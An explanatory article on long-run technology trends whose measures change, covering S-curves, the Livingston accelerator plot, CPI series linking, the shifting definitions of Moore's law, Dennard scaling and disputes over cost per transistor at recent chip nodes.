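# Long-run technology trends whose measure changes, from Moore's law to AI progress

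## How a growth trend can continue under a changed measure

A technology trend is a series of measurements of some quantity over time, such as the number of components on a computer chip or the energy of a particle accelerator's beam. That quantity is the trend's measure, or metric, and a full description of it includes its unit and the rule for choosing which data points go on the chart. Many technology trends rise by a roughly constant percentage each year, and a few have done so for half a century or more, well beyond the life of the technology they began with. Such a record can reflect steady progress, but it can also come about because people replaced the measure when the original one slowed, or joined the records of several technologies into one line. The difference matters most to forecasters, who extend these trends into the future.

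The best-known examples come from computing hardware, and newer ones from artificial intelligence. A transistor is a tiny electronic switch. Chipmakers build billions of them onto chips to compute and store data. A die is one piece of silicon that carries a circuit made of transistors. In AI, pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a later stage that rewards the model for successful outputs. A reasoning model has learned, largely through RL, to work through a problem in text before it answers.

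### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same proportion in every equal interval. If it starts at Q₀ and grows at a yearly rate g (0.10 for 10%), its value after t years is

Q(t) = Q₀ (1 + g)^t

The doubling time T is the number of years after which (1 + g)^T equals 2. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

A quantity growing 10% a year doubles about every 7.3 years. Doubling every two years requires growth of about 41% a year. Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. Over twenty years, a quantity that doubles every two years grows 1,024-fold, while one that doubles every three years grows only about 100-fold.

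Charts of such trends nearly always use a logarithmic vertical axis, on which steps of equal height multiply the value by the same factor. The logarithm of Q(t) is log Q₀ + t log(1 + g), a straight line with slope log(1 + g). Steady exponential growth therefore looks straight, and a bend marks a trend break, a date at which the growth rate changes.

### S-curves and envelope curves

Single technologies rarely stay on a straight line. They tend to start slowly, speed up and then level off, which gives an S-curve. In the studies covered by *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extrapolating trends, the S-curve was the most common shape of growth curve. The standard version is the logistic curve:

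Y(t) = L / (1 + a e^(−bt))

Here L is the ceiling, and a and b set the position and steepness of the curve. The proportional growth rate is b(1 − Y/L). While Y is a tiny fraction of L, that rate is almost constant, so the early part of an S-curve is very hard to tell from an exponential. Even when Y reaches a tenth of L, the growth rate has fallen by only a tenth. A forecaster with only early data therefore has little basis for estimating the ceiling.

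A series of S-curves can still produce a long exponential. Particle accelerators are the classic case. The accelerator expert M. Stanley Livingston observed in a 1954 book that new machines raised the energy record tenfold every six years, according to Symmetry's *Livingston plot*, which is a doubling time of about 22 months. No one design kept up this pace, and physicists moved from electrostatic generators and cyclotrons to synchrotrons and then to colliders. An envelope curve follows the best value that any of several overlapping S-curves has reached. *New Particle Acceleration Techniques* (Sessler, 1988) attributes the exponential to this envelope and "not any particular technique".

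An envelope stays straight on a log axis only if each new technology raises the ceiling by a similar factor and successors arrive at fairly regular intervals. The logistic formula does not guarantee a successor. Sessler concluded that staying near the Livingston curve would take new techniques. They have not come fast enough, and *Ultimate Limits of Future Colliders* (2022) describes a noticeable slow-down in the energy frontier over the past couple of decades. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has made a much stronger claim, summarized by Fisher and Severini (2025) in *Making AI Inevitable*, that individual technologies level off but a "cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the last, produces constant exponential growth overall. The accelerator record counts against treating this as a general law. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* is more cautious, noting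 that extrapolation gets harder when the forces behind a trend change substantially.

### Redefinition and stitching

A growth trend can be extended in two ways. Metric redefinition changes the quantity being measured but keeps the trend's name. Moore's law is the famous example. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, the chip engineer Chris Mack traces several changes in its meaning, and Mollick (2006) even calls it a number of different laws. Paradigm stitching follows the same quantity across successive technologies. For example, a chart of beam energy can run from cyclotrons to synchrotrons, using the electronvolt as its unit throughout.

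The Livingston plot, which tracks the energy of particle accelerators over time, puts two kinds of machine on one scale. Early accelerators fired a beam at a stationary target, whereas colliders smash two beams together head-on, which makes far more energy available in the collision. The plot places each collider at the energy a single beam would need to produce the same collision with a proton at rest. By this measure, the Large Hadron Collider sits near 100,000 TeV (trillion electronvolts), though *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* (2018) gives the energy of its protons as 6.5 TeV. The converted energy rises with the square of the collision energy, so a collider with beams twice as energetic is plotted at four times the energy.

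This conversion is defensible because physicists care about the energy of the collision, and the conversion puts both kinds of machine on a common scale for that energy. But the plot can mislead readers if the conversion isn't explained. Symmetry left the note on units off its version and later published a correction. Anyone who took the axis for beam energy would have overestimated the Large Hadron Collider's by a factor of about 15,000.

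In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) built a single series of computing power across seven technologies, from hand calculation through mechanical devices, relays and vacuum tubes to the microprocessor. The measure also changes. For the earliest machines, it is essentially the time needed to add numbers. Later measures are formulas that combine calculation speed with memory and word length, then instructions per second, and finally suites of test programs. Relative to hand calculation, computing power rises about two trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006.

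Nordhaus acknowledges that an ideal index would weight each task by its economic importance, but the data for that do not exist. He also notes that estimates for early machines differ by as much as a factor of three. That difference is negligible against a two-trillion-fold rise, but it matters for the period before the Second World War, when the best machines were only ten to a hundred times as fast as a person with pencil and paper. The total growth is therefore much more certain than the growth rate in the early years.

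### A worked example

Suppose a measure doubles every two years for ten years, growing 32-fold (2⁵). Its growth then slows to 10% a year, so it grows only about 2.6-fold over the next ten years. At year ten, commentators switch to a new measure, which doubles every two years for the following decade. They join the two series by starting the new one at the old measure's year-ten value.

| Year | Old measure | Joined line |
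|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 32 |
| 20 | about 83 | 1,024 |

The joined line is perfectly straight on a log axis. It ends about twelve times higher than the old measure, but a reader who sees only the joined line can't tell. The gap can look small even when both lines are plotted. On a chart like Nordhaus's, whose axis covers fifteen powers of ten, a factor of twelve takes up about 7% of the height.

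The joined line may describe the second decade better than the old measure, which rose 83-fold over the twenty years. If the new measure is a better guide to what people care about, the 32-fold growth of the second decade is real and the old measure misses most of it. But the joined line also contains a hidden assumption that the new measure would have grown as fast as the old one in the first decade. If the new measure had grown by only 10% a year before the switch, it too would have risen about 83-fold over the twenty years. Neither measure would have grown 1,024-fold, because the joined line uses each measure only in its fast decade.

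### Linking two series through an overlap

Statistical offices regularly change their measures. A consumer price index tracks the cost of a basket of goods, which they update as households change what they buy. Britain's Office for National Statistics updates its basket and weights every year. Statistics Canada joins successive baskets at a common "link month" so that the index has no break, according to *The Canadian Consumer Price Index Reference Paper*.

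The method depends on an overlap period, in which the office calculates both the old index and the new one. The IMF's *Updating CPI Weights and Linking New to Previous CPI Series* gives an example for food and non-alcoholic drinks. In December 2017 the old index is 119.88 and the new one starts at 100. Dividing the old value by the new gives a link factor of about 1.199, and the office multiplies every later value of the new index by it. This changes the level of the new index without changing its growth rate, so if the new index rises by 1%, to 101, the continued series also rises by 1%, to about 121.1.

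This is legitimate partly because the basket is only a sample, and the office is still measuring how fast consumer prices are rising when the sample changes. Updates also follow a regular schedule, so nobody waits for an unwelcome result before changing the index. The overlap lets the office check the new index against the old one. In another of the IMF's examples, the two indexes run side by side through 2017, and their twelve-month inflation rates never differ by more than 0.4 percentage points. Even then, the IMF wants offices to warn users that the new series is "not strictly comparable" with the old.

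An overlap of a single month cannot provide that check, because it only fixes the level at which the two lines meet, and any two series can meet at a point. In the worked example above, the evidence would come from a long period in which both measures were recorded, and there they disagree badly, with one growing 2.6-fold and the other 32-fold over the same ten years.

The same technique partly works for computers. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) combined three successive versions of the SPEC benchmarks, which are industry-standard test programs for processors, into one series. They linked the versions through reference machines that had scores on more than one version. They also wanted to include graphics processors (GPUs), which had taken over a growing share of the world's computing, but they had no data on the size of that share, so they tried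 different assumptions about it.

Coyle and Hampton's fitted rate for 2015 to 2022 implies that the cost of computation on ordinary processors alone halves in about 21 years. If GPUs made up 1% of use in 2006 and that share grew by 10% a year, the halving time for all chips falls to about 16 years. If the share grew by 30% a year, it falls to less than four years. The chips and prices are the same in each case, and only the assumed GPU share differs. Coyle and Hampton published the whole range, which is appropriate because that share is a guess.

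### Five questions for any long trend

1. What exactly is the measure? The answer has to cover the choice of data points as well as the unit. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), for example, is concerned with trends through record-breaking performances across a whole field, and not with individual product generations or companies. A line through typical products could have a different slope, and moving from records to typical products changes the measure even if the unit stays put.

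2. Who chose the measure, and did they choose it before or after seeing the data? A price office commits itself to a basket and then finds out what happens to prices. Someone who picks a measure afterwards can look over many candidates, and one of them will probably still be growing at the old rate.

3. What did the old measure do afterwards? It may have stopped, slowed or carried on unnoticed. Coyle and Hampton kept two kinds of score apart: speed, the time that a machine takes over one task, and throughput, the number of tasks that it completes in a given time. Improvement in speed slackened around 2005, while throughput went on improving at about its earlier pace until around 2015. A chart that moved from speed to throughput in 2005 would have hidden the bend for ten years.

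4. Is there an overlap in which people recorded both measures? If there is none, the height of the join is an assumption. If there is a long one, it shows whether the two measures ever moved together.

5. Does the new measure track what people used the old one for? Someone waiting for one long calculation to finish gets little from higher throughput, while a company that serves thousands of customers at once may get nearly everything it wanted. The question applies to measures that never changed, too. *Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale* points out that the masses of the known elementary particles are spread fairly evenly along a logarithmic scale of energy. On that view the logarithm of a collider's energy is the proper gauge of its power to make discoveries, and decades of exponential growth in energy bought only a steady, linear advance in physics.

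## Moore's law from component counts to clock speed

People usually state Moore's law as either a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years or a doubling of computer speed every eighteen months. Gordon Moore's original version was about the cheapest way to make electronic components. The other two versions came later and developed in different ways.

### The cheapest number of components

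In 1965 Moore was director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, which combine transistors and other components on a single piece of silicon. These circuits were so expensive that the military was almost the only customer, and skeptics argued that they would stay expensive. Moore recalled their reasoning at a public event transcribed in the trade newsletter Microprocessor Report (2005). If only 20% of transistors work, a circuit of eight will work 0.2⁸ of the time, or less than three times in a million. Chris Mack explains in his IEEE Spectrum history that this was a mistake because defects take up space. A single flaw can ruin several neighbouring transistors, so the probabilities don't simply multiply.

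Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, made the case with a cost curve. A simple chip and its package cost about the same to make whether they hold five components or ten, so at first each extra component lowers the average cost. But a more complex chip is more likely to contain a fatal defect. The yield (the share of chips that work) falls, and eventually the working chips have to pay for so many failures that the cost per component rises again. The curve is therefore U-shaped. With n components per chip, a cost C for each chip made and a yield Y(n), the cost per working component is

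C / (n Y(n))

Moore gave no formula for the yield. As an illustration, suppose it falls exponentially, as e^(−n/m), where m is the number of components that contain one fatal defect on average. The cost per component is then lowest at n = m, where it is about 2.7 C/m. If engineers halve the density of defects, m doubles, so the design with the lowest cost per component has twice as many components, and each costs half as much.

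Moore's measure was the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component. It was about ten in 1962, according to Moore's *1995 SPIE Speech*, and about 50 in 1965. For 1970 he expected 1,000, with each component costing a tenth as much as in 1965. Engineers could build chips with more components than that number, and many chips had fewer. Moore counted resistors, diodes and capacitors as well as transistors, and Mack notes that many early chips had more resistors than transistors.

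Moore based the yearly doubling on five data points, which the Computer History Museum's *1965* dates to between 1959 and 1964. Each represented a Fairchild product. The first was a single transistor, and the last, according to Mollick's 2006 history of the law, was a chip the company had not yet released. Moore extended the line by ten years and projected 65,000 components in 1975.

His figures don't quite agree, as Microprocessor Report (2004) pointed out. Fifty components in 1965, doubling every year, become 1,600 in 1970 and 51,200 in 1975. His 65,000 for 1975 makes sense if he read it off the trend line, because one component in 1959 doubles sixteen times by 1975, and 2¹⁶ is 65,536. His 1,000 for 1970 came from his cost curves, whereas the trend line would have given about 2,000. This factor-of-two difference hardly matters for Moore's stated purpose, which was to persuade people that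 integrated circuits would become cheap.

### The 1975 revision

Moore later counted nine doublings in those ten years instead of the ten he had predicted. By 1975 he had also changed his measure. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975), an engineering conference paper, plotted the component counts of the most complex chips instead of the counts that minimized cost per component. The two numbers may have been close in practice, but the most complex chip didn't necessarily have the lowest cost per component.

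He then divided the growth since 1959 among three causes. Their effects multiply, but they can be added if each is expressed as a number of doublings.

| Cause of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger dies | about 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines and spaces | about 32 | 5.0 |
| Better circuit and device design | about 100 | 6.7 |
| All three | about 65,000 | 16 |

Design had contributed most, largely by filling space that earlier chips had wasted. Moore thought the gains from design were nearly exhausted. His 1975 data point was a charge-coupled device (CCD) memory, which packs its storage cells into a tight grid, and he saw room for at most another factor of four. The other two causes had supplied 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 21 months. Moore forecast a slightly slower pace, writing that by the end of the decade the slope "might approximate a doubling every two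 years". In 2005 he put the actual pace since 1975 at one doubling every 21 months.

Moore got the slope about right, though events did not follow his reasoning. CCD memories failed commercially because slight radioactivity in the packaging corrupted the stored data. Mollick points out that the slowdown therefore came almost at once, and chips ended up with fewer components than Moore's revised line implied. Mollick also thinks the timing of the announcement protected the law's reputation, because Moore changed the doubling time before the growth rate fell and so seemed to have foreseen the drop. Some of that apparent foresight came from knowing what Intel's engineers had in development.

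### The eighteen-month version

At the 2005 event, Dave House, who spent 22 years at Intel, explained the other popular figure, 18 months. He said the two-year doubling of transistors was not much use for selling microprocessors, but it allowed their performance to double about every 18 months, so Intel promoted that number. People then began to say that transistors doubled every 18 months. According to Microprocessor Report's transcript, Moore agreed that House deserved the credit. A year earlier, the newsletter had published a guess that people were averaging 12 months and 24.

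Doubling every 18 months instead of every two years means growth of 59% a year instead of 41%, and about 100-fold over a decade instead of 32-fold. If performance rises in proportion to the number of transistors, the remaining growth of about 12% a year, compounded with the 41%, has to come from other sources, mainly transistors that switch faster.

The 2004 article in Microprocessor Report compared three doubling times with real chips, starting from 50 components in 1965. Doubling every 12 months would have produced chips with 27.4 trillion transistors by 2004, doubling every 18 months 3.3 billion, and doubling every 24 months 37 million. Intel's Pentium 4, an ordinary desktop processor, had 125 million, and its largest Itanium 2, a server chip that sold for $4,226, had 592 million. The article described the 24-month rate as about right, although the Pentium 4 had roughly three times as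 many transistors as that rate predicts and the Itanium 2 sixteen times as many.

Much of that error comes from applying the two-year pace to the years before 1975, when counts doubled almost annually. Nine doublings up to 1975, followed by one every two years, give 593 million. The Itanium 2 matches this figure so closely by coincidence, but its design helps explain why it lands near the line. It was the record-holder of the group, and it carried nine megabytes of cache, a fast memory built by repeating one simple cell. At the usual six transistors per bit, the cache accounts for about 450 million of its transistors. The Pentium 4 had about a fifth as many transistors as the line implies, which put it four and a half years behind.

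### Changes in what the law covered

Mollick's history is largely about such choices of data. Moore's 1975 chart has no points for 1965 to 1968 because, as he explained in 1979, it was hard to identify any product from those years whose complexity came close to the potential limit. Leaving those chips out fit his purpose of tracking that limit. But in 1977 his Intel cofounder Robert Noyce used the same graph in two widely read magazine articles, with a label that covered circuits in general. Readers could reasonably conclude that chips as a whole had followed the line for almost twenty years. Mollick writes that the record would have looked much less regular with the missing years filled in.

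The kind of chip plotted also changed. In the late 1970s dynamic memory chips (DRAM) became the usual data points, because their repeating cells made them the densest products available. Microprocessors would have fallen below the line. They were plotted again later, by transistor count or instructions per second, and by the 1990s people were using "Moore's law" to refer to trends in memory density, processor transistor counts and processor speed.

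Mollick fitted a curve to transistors per square millimetre for 43 DRAM chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. He found a doubling about every 26 months, and the curve explained 76% of the variation. He took this as support for the law in that period, but his measure leaves out the growth in die size that Moore had counted, so the support is weaker than it sounds. Mack's rates are for whole chips, with memory doubling about every 18 months and logic chips about every two years. Moore's 1975 forecast was also loose enough that people could have accepted any of these rates as Moore's law.

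Mack divides the history of Moore's law by what chipmakers were trying to do. In Moore's Law 1.0, they put more components on each chip. In Moore's Law 2.0, which became dominant in the 1990s, they made transistors smaller and cheaper even where the number per chip did not rise. Most chips in cars, appliances and toys did not need the maximum number of transistors. Writing in 2015, he expected a version 3.0, in which chipmakers would combine logic with sensors and other previously separate parts. He conceded that this phase would have no regular road map. It also has no unit or growth rate, so nobody could show that the prediction had failed.

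### Predictions and targets

Moore insisted in 2005 that his first paper was not a challenge to the industry. Mollick thinks it became one around 1980, through competition in memory chips. American firms had led in 16-kilobit chips. For the 64-kilobit generation, most of them tried to introduce techniques that would also serve the generation after it, and they ran into delays. Japanese firms improved their 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. Memory chips were interchangeable and costs fell quickly with volume, so firms that arrived late, whether because they moved slowly or because they aimed too far ahead, had to sell at low prices before their own costs had come down.

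Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that Moore acted much more deliberately, designing the law as a tool for driving innovation, selling chips and beating competitors. In this account, Intel depended on other companies for materials and manufacturing equipment, so Moore and his associates promoted the law across the industry and set up the national and international roadmaps that coordinated suppliers. This is hard to reconcile with Moore's own recollection to Mollick that he doubted anyone was planning a business around the 1975 forecast. Both accounts could be partly right if most of the promotion came later. Either way, firms eventually planned around the curve.

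Because chipmakers treated Moore's law as a schedule, its accuracy is evidence of the resources they committed to meeting it, more than of how well it predicted the technology. The schedule could hold even as the cost of meeting it rose. Mack reports that lithography tools, the machines that print patterns onto silicon, cost 100 times as much in 2015 as 35 years earlier. They also worked 100 times as fast, so chipmakers could still afford to keep to the schedule. Transistor counts alone would not have shown how much the schedule depended on that increase in speed.

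Firms that coordinate on a two-year cycle also have a reason to go neither faster nor slower, so the data points cluster around the trend line more tightly than they would if each firm set its own pace. And when the target is a transistor count, a designer can meet it with whichever kind of transistor is easiest to add. The 2004 article considers the objection that the Itanium's huge cache was an easy way to keep up with Moore's law, but replies that cache can improve performance as much as extra logic. A long, smooth record is therefore a poor guide to when the trend will end. Better evidence is how much firms have to spend to stay on schedule and whether customers still benefit enough to pay for it.

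### Dennard scaling

For about three decades customers benefited greatly, because smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Moore noticed in 1965 that shrinking a circuit lets it run faster for the same power per unit area. Robert Dennard's group at IBM worked out the rule in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974). They considered a transistor whose dimensions and voltages all shrink by the same factor k, while the doping, the concentration of added impurities in the silicon, increases by k. The electric field, which is voltage divided by distance, stays the same, so the smaller transistor behaves like a scale model of the larger one.

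The power that a transistor uses in switching is roughly

P = C V² f

Here C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the switching frequency. Capacitance is proportional to area divided by the thickness of the insulating layer. Area falls by k² and thickness by k, so C falls by k. The delay of a circuit is proportional to CV/I, where I is the current. All three of these quantities fall by k, so the delay does as well, and the circuit can run k times as fast. Power per transistor therefore changes by

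(1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k²

Each transistor also takes up 1/k² of the old area, so k² times as many fit in the same space. This cancels the drop in power per transistor, so the power per square millimetre does not change. Dennard and colleagues built transistors at two scales, with k = 5, and found that the smaller transistor's electrical measurements closely matched the larger one's divided by five.

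The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) argues that transistor counts could not have kept growing for decades without Dennard scaling, because the chips would have melted. That seems right for the period before 2005. But counts kept rising after Dennard scaling ended, so it can't be strictly necessary. Once it ended, engineers could no longer add transistors and raise the clock speed at the same time without producing more heat.

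### Why clock speeds levelled off

A processor's clock sets the pace of its operations, and computer advertisements displayed its frequency prominently. To raise the frequency within a fixed power limit, engineers had to keep lowering the voltage. Dennard and colleagues had identified the obstacle to lowering it in 1974. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate, the terminal that controls it, passes a threshold. Below the threshold, some current still flows. It falls exponentially as the gate voltage drops, at a rate that depends on temperature and does not improve when the transistor shrinks.

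At room temperature, the current typically drops roughly tenfold for every 0.1 volts below the threshold. The larger of Dennard's transistors had a threshold of about 2 volts, so with the gate at zero its leakage is 10²⁰ times smaller than the current at the threshold. In the smaller transistor, with a threshold of 0.4 volts, the leakage is only 10⁴ times smaller, and at 0.2 volts it would be only 100 times smaller. One transistor that leaks a hundredth of its threshold current wastes little power, but hundreds of millions of them waste a lot, even when idle. Reducing the chip's absolute temperature by the same factor as its dimensions would in principle restore the scaling. For k = 5 that means cooling it from room temperature to about −210°C, which would change the transistors' other properties.

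Mack dates the trouble to the early 2000s, when transistor dimensions fell below 100 nanometres. To keep leakage under control, engineers stopped making large cuts in voltage. The table shows the effect of one generation of shrinkage after that change, with k = 1.4, which doubles the number of transistors in a given area.

| Change per generation | Dennard scaling | Voltage fixed, clock rising | Voltage and clock fixed |
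|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Voltage | ÷ 1.4 | unchanged | unchanged |
| Clock frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | unchanged |
| Power per transistor | ÷ 2 | unchanged | ÷ 1.4 |
| Transistors per unit area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Power per unit area | unchanged | × 2 | × 1.4 |

In the middle column, power density grows by k², so a 100-watt chip of fixed size would need about 750 watts after three generations. Even with a constant clock speed, heat increases by 40% each generation unless some transistors sit idle or switch less often.

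Rising clock rates added to the heat from leakage. They grew by almost 40% a year between 1986 and 2003, according to Hennessy and Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture* (2017), whereas Dennard's rule allowed for a factor of 1.4 every two years, or about 18% a year. Designers got much of the extra speed by dividing each instruction into shorter steps, so that the clock ticked faster but less happened in each tick. As a result, power density was climbing even before the voltage stopped falling. Moore recalled an Intel engineer's chart that showed it had passed the power density of a nuclear reactor and was a few years from that of the sun's surface.

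In 2004, Intel gave up on raising the Pentium 4's clock speed above 3.8 gigahertz. Clock rates have risen by less than 2% a year since 2003, according to Hennessy and Patterson's figures. Growth in single-processor performance on standard test programs slowed more gradually, because designers still found ways to do more in each clock cycle.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
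| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | 6 years |
| after 2015 | 3.5% | 20 years |

So House's figure of 18 months was only slightly optimistic for the years when Intel was promoting it. The later rows probably overstate the performance of a single processor, because from about 2007 the fastest results came from compilers that automatically spread parts of the test programs across several processors.

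### Many cores and Amdahl's law

Each generation still gave chipmakers more transistors, which they used to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. Several slower cores can do more work than one fast core on the same power. Within a given design, a higher clock speed needs a higher voltage, so by the power formula, power rises roughly with the cube of frequency over a limited range. A core that runs at 80% of full speed and 80% of full voltage uses about half the power (0.8³ = 0.51). Two such cores use about as much power as one at full speed and can do 1.6 times as much work.

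They can do so only if the work divides. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described the limit that now carries his name. Let p be the share of a job's running time that cores can divide among themselves, while the remaining 1 − p has to run on one core. With N cores, the job speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Take a program in which 90% of the work can be shared, and suppose that the number of cores doubles every two years.

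| Year | Cores | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 8 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 16 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 32 | 7.8 |

After ten years the chip has 32 times as many cores and the program runs 7.8 times as fast. The last doubling of cores adds about 22%. Adding more cores can never make the program more than 10 times as fast, because the tenth of the work that can't be divided among cores takes as long as ever. To get a 16-fold speed-up from 32 cores, programmers would have to make about 97% of the work divisible.

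The formula allows larger speedups for other kinds of work. A web server handles thousands of separate requests, and a graphics chip computes many parts of an image independently, so p is close to 1 for both. Amdahl's limit also assumes a job of fixed size, but people with more cores often take on larger problems, in which the divisible part tends to grow faster than the rest.

### Which versions held after 2005

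The number of transistors per chip continued to grow exponentially, though the rate depends on the starting point. Mack wrote in 2015 that manufacturers could economically put more than 10 billion transistors on a logic chip. That is a doubling at least every 1.7 years from the Pentium 4's 125 million in 2004, but the doubling time could be as long as 2.7 years if we start from the Itanium 2's 592 million. The second comparison is closer to like for like, because Mack also noted that few chips came anywhere near 10 billion. The 2004 article had included a proposal from Dave Epstein, a member of the newsletter's editorial board, to keep the measure and let the doubling time lengthen by six months every decade. His proposal would have put the doubling time at about three years for 2004 to 2015, which is longer than either estimate.

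Moore's original concern, cheaper components, also fared well for some years, although the record of cost per transistor after 2010 is in dispute.

The 18-month version of Moore's law did not hold for the performance of single programs. It implied a 256-fold gain between 2003 and 2015, but Hennessy and Patterson's rates compound to about eightfold. Clock speed, which many buyers had treated as equivalent to performance, fell behind that pace sooner and by more.

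Performance kept growing exponentially mainly when measured as throughput, the number of tasks completed in a given time. In Coyle and Hampton's series, throughput kept up its earlier pace until around 2015. In December 2004, just after Intel's retreat from higher frequencies, Microprocessor Report argued that throughput mattered and clock speed did not. The article could cite servers and supercomputers that had already used multicore chips successfully, and throughput had always been the better measure for their operators, even though the timing makes the change of measure look like an attempt to rescue the trend. But an existing single-core program gained almost nothing from the extra cores until someone rewrote it.

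## Cost per transistor and the names of chip generations

Moore based his original measure on the cheapest way to make components, so cost is a direct test of his law. Transistor counts kept rising after 2005, but it is harder to tell whether each transistor kept getting cheaper, because chipmakers publish few of their costs and analysts disagree about which costs to include.

### Calculating the cost of a transistor

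Chipmakers process silicon in round wafers, which for advanced chips are now 300 millimetres across, and then cut each wafer into dies. If a finished wafer costs W and contains G working dies with N transistors each, the cost per transistor is

W / (G × N)

Cost per transistor also equals the cost of a square millimetre of working silicon multiplied by the area one transistor takes up. A new process node (a generation of manufacturing technology, such as "28 nm" or "3 nm") usually raises the cost per square millimetre and lowers the area per transistor.

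For decades, cost per transistor fell mainly because transistors got smaller. Flamm (2020), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, reports that each node typically halved the area per transistor, while the cost of processing a given area barely changed over long periods. Cost per transistor therefore halved with each node. A new node every three years means a fall of 21% a year. From the mid-1990s, nodes came every two years, which means a fall of about 29% a year.

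Processing a wafer became more expensive at each node, but every so often the industry moved to larger wafers, which brought the cost per area back down. It last did so around 2002, with 300 mm wafers. Chipmakers expected 450 mm wafers at the 22 nm node, but they never arrived. According to Mack's history in IEEE Spectrum, over the decade to 2015 cost per area rose about 10% a year while the area per transistor shrank about 25% a year. Cost per transistor therefore still fell about 17% a year (1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825). If cost per area keeps rising 10% a year, cost per transistor will stop falling once the yearly shrink drops to 9%.

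### The dispute over 28 nm

The 28 nm node went into mass production around 2012. Two years later Zvi Or-Bach, the chief executive of MonolithIC 3D, argued that it was the last one to make transistors cheaper. He had a commercial interest in the claim, because his company works on stacking circuits vertically as an alternative to shrinking them. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, Milind Shah of Google later found that the cost of 100 million gates had not fallen since 28 nm. Gates are the small groups of transistors that carry out single logical operations. PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* notes that in Google's figures transistors at 5 nm and 3 nm cost slightly more.

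The behaviour of chip buyers is further evidence of this. Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom design chips and pay contract manufacturers, known as foundries, to make them. Flamm reports that all four complained publicly that their costs had stopped falling or were falling more slowly. Customers have reasons to complain about prices in any year, but Nvidia and AMD also skipped the 20 nm node for their graphics chips and waited five years after 28 nm to move to a new node. They would probably have moved sooner if the denser chips had also been cheaper.

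Intel, which made its own chips, disagreed. Holt, who ran Intel's manufacturing, accepted in *Moore's Law* (2016) that the cost of each square millimetre was rising faster than before, but argued that Intel had increased density faster still. The table shows values that Flamm read off a chart Holt presented to investors in 2015, with each quantity set to 1 at the 130 nm node.

| Node | First product | Cost per mm² | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
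|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2002 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 2006 | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 32 nm | 2010 | 1.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 14 nm | 2014 | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

By these figures, the cost of a transistor fell 22% a year between 22 nm and 14 nm, faster than at any earlier step in the series. Foundry customers were reporting no decline at the time.

Flamm gives reasons to distrust the chart. The area per transistor drops by the same 38% at each of the five steps from 130 nm to 22 nm, which looks more like a trend line than a set of measurements. Intel also revised its past figures. In 2012 it told investors that cost per transistor had fallen 89% between the 90 nm and 22 nm nodes, but by 2015 it put that fall at 74%. The slower earlier decline made the latest step look like an acceleration. Flamm thinks the revision likely came from a change of definition.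 Intel used to divide the number of transistors on a real chip by the area of its die. It apparently switched to a theoretical area per transistor, which leaves out the space that real chips need for wiring.

The two sides also count different things. Intel's figures cover its own manufacturing costs and probably leave out research. A foundry's customer also pays the foundry's profit, and may include the cost of designing the chip and making the masks, the stencils used to print it. Flamm cites an estimate that the cost of designing an advanced chip rose from under $30 million at 90 nm to $270 million at 14 nm. A design cost of $270 million adds $270 to each chip if a company makes a million of them, but only $2.70 if it makes a hundred million. Intel sold hundreds of millions of processors a year, so its transistors could well have become cheaper while a smaller company's became more expensive.

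Intel's advantage did not last. Its next node, 10 nm, slipped from 2017 to 2019. Flamm calculates that the delay cut the yearly decline in cost per transistor from 21% to under 10%, even if the new node lowered the cost by as much as Holt had projected.

### Wafer prices at 3 nm and 2 nm

The newest evidence comes from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most of the world's advanced chips. TSMC said its 2 nm node fits at least 1.15 times as many transistors per unit area as its 3 nm node, according to Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*. It doesn't publish wafer prices, and the press reports conflict. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) compares two reports that put a 2 nm wafer at about $30,000, but one puts a 3 nm wafer at around $20,000 and the other at $25,000 to $27,000.

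Suppose a 3 nm wafer yields 600 working dies with 10 billion transistors each. With 15% higher density and the same share of defective dies, a 2 nm wafer yields 690 of them.

| Report | 3 nm wafer | 2 nm wafer | Per billion transistors, 3 nm | Per billion transistors, 2 nm | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower 3 nm price | $20,000 | $30,000 | $3.33 | $4.35 | +30% |
| Higher 3 nm price | $26,000 | $30,000 | $4.33 | $4.35 | none |

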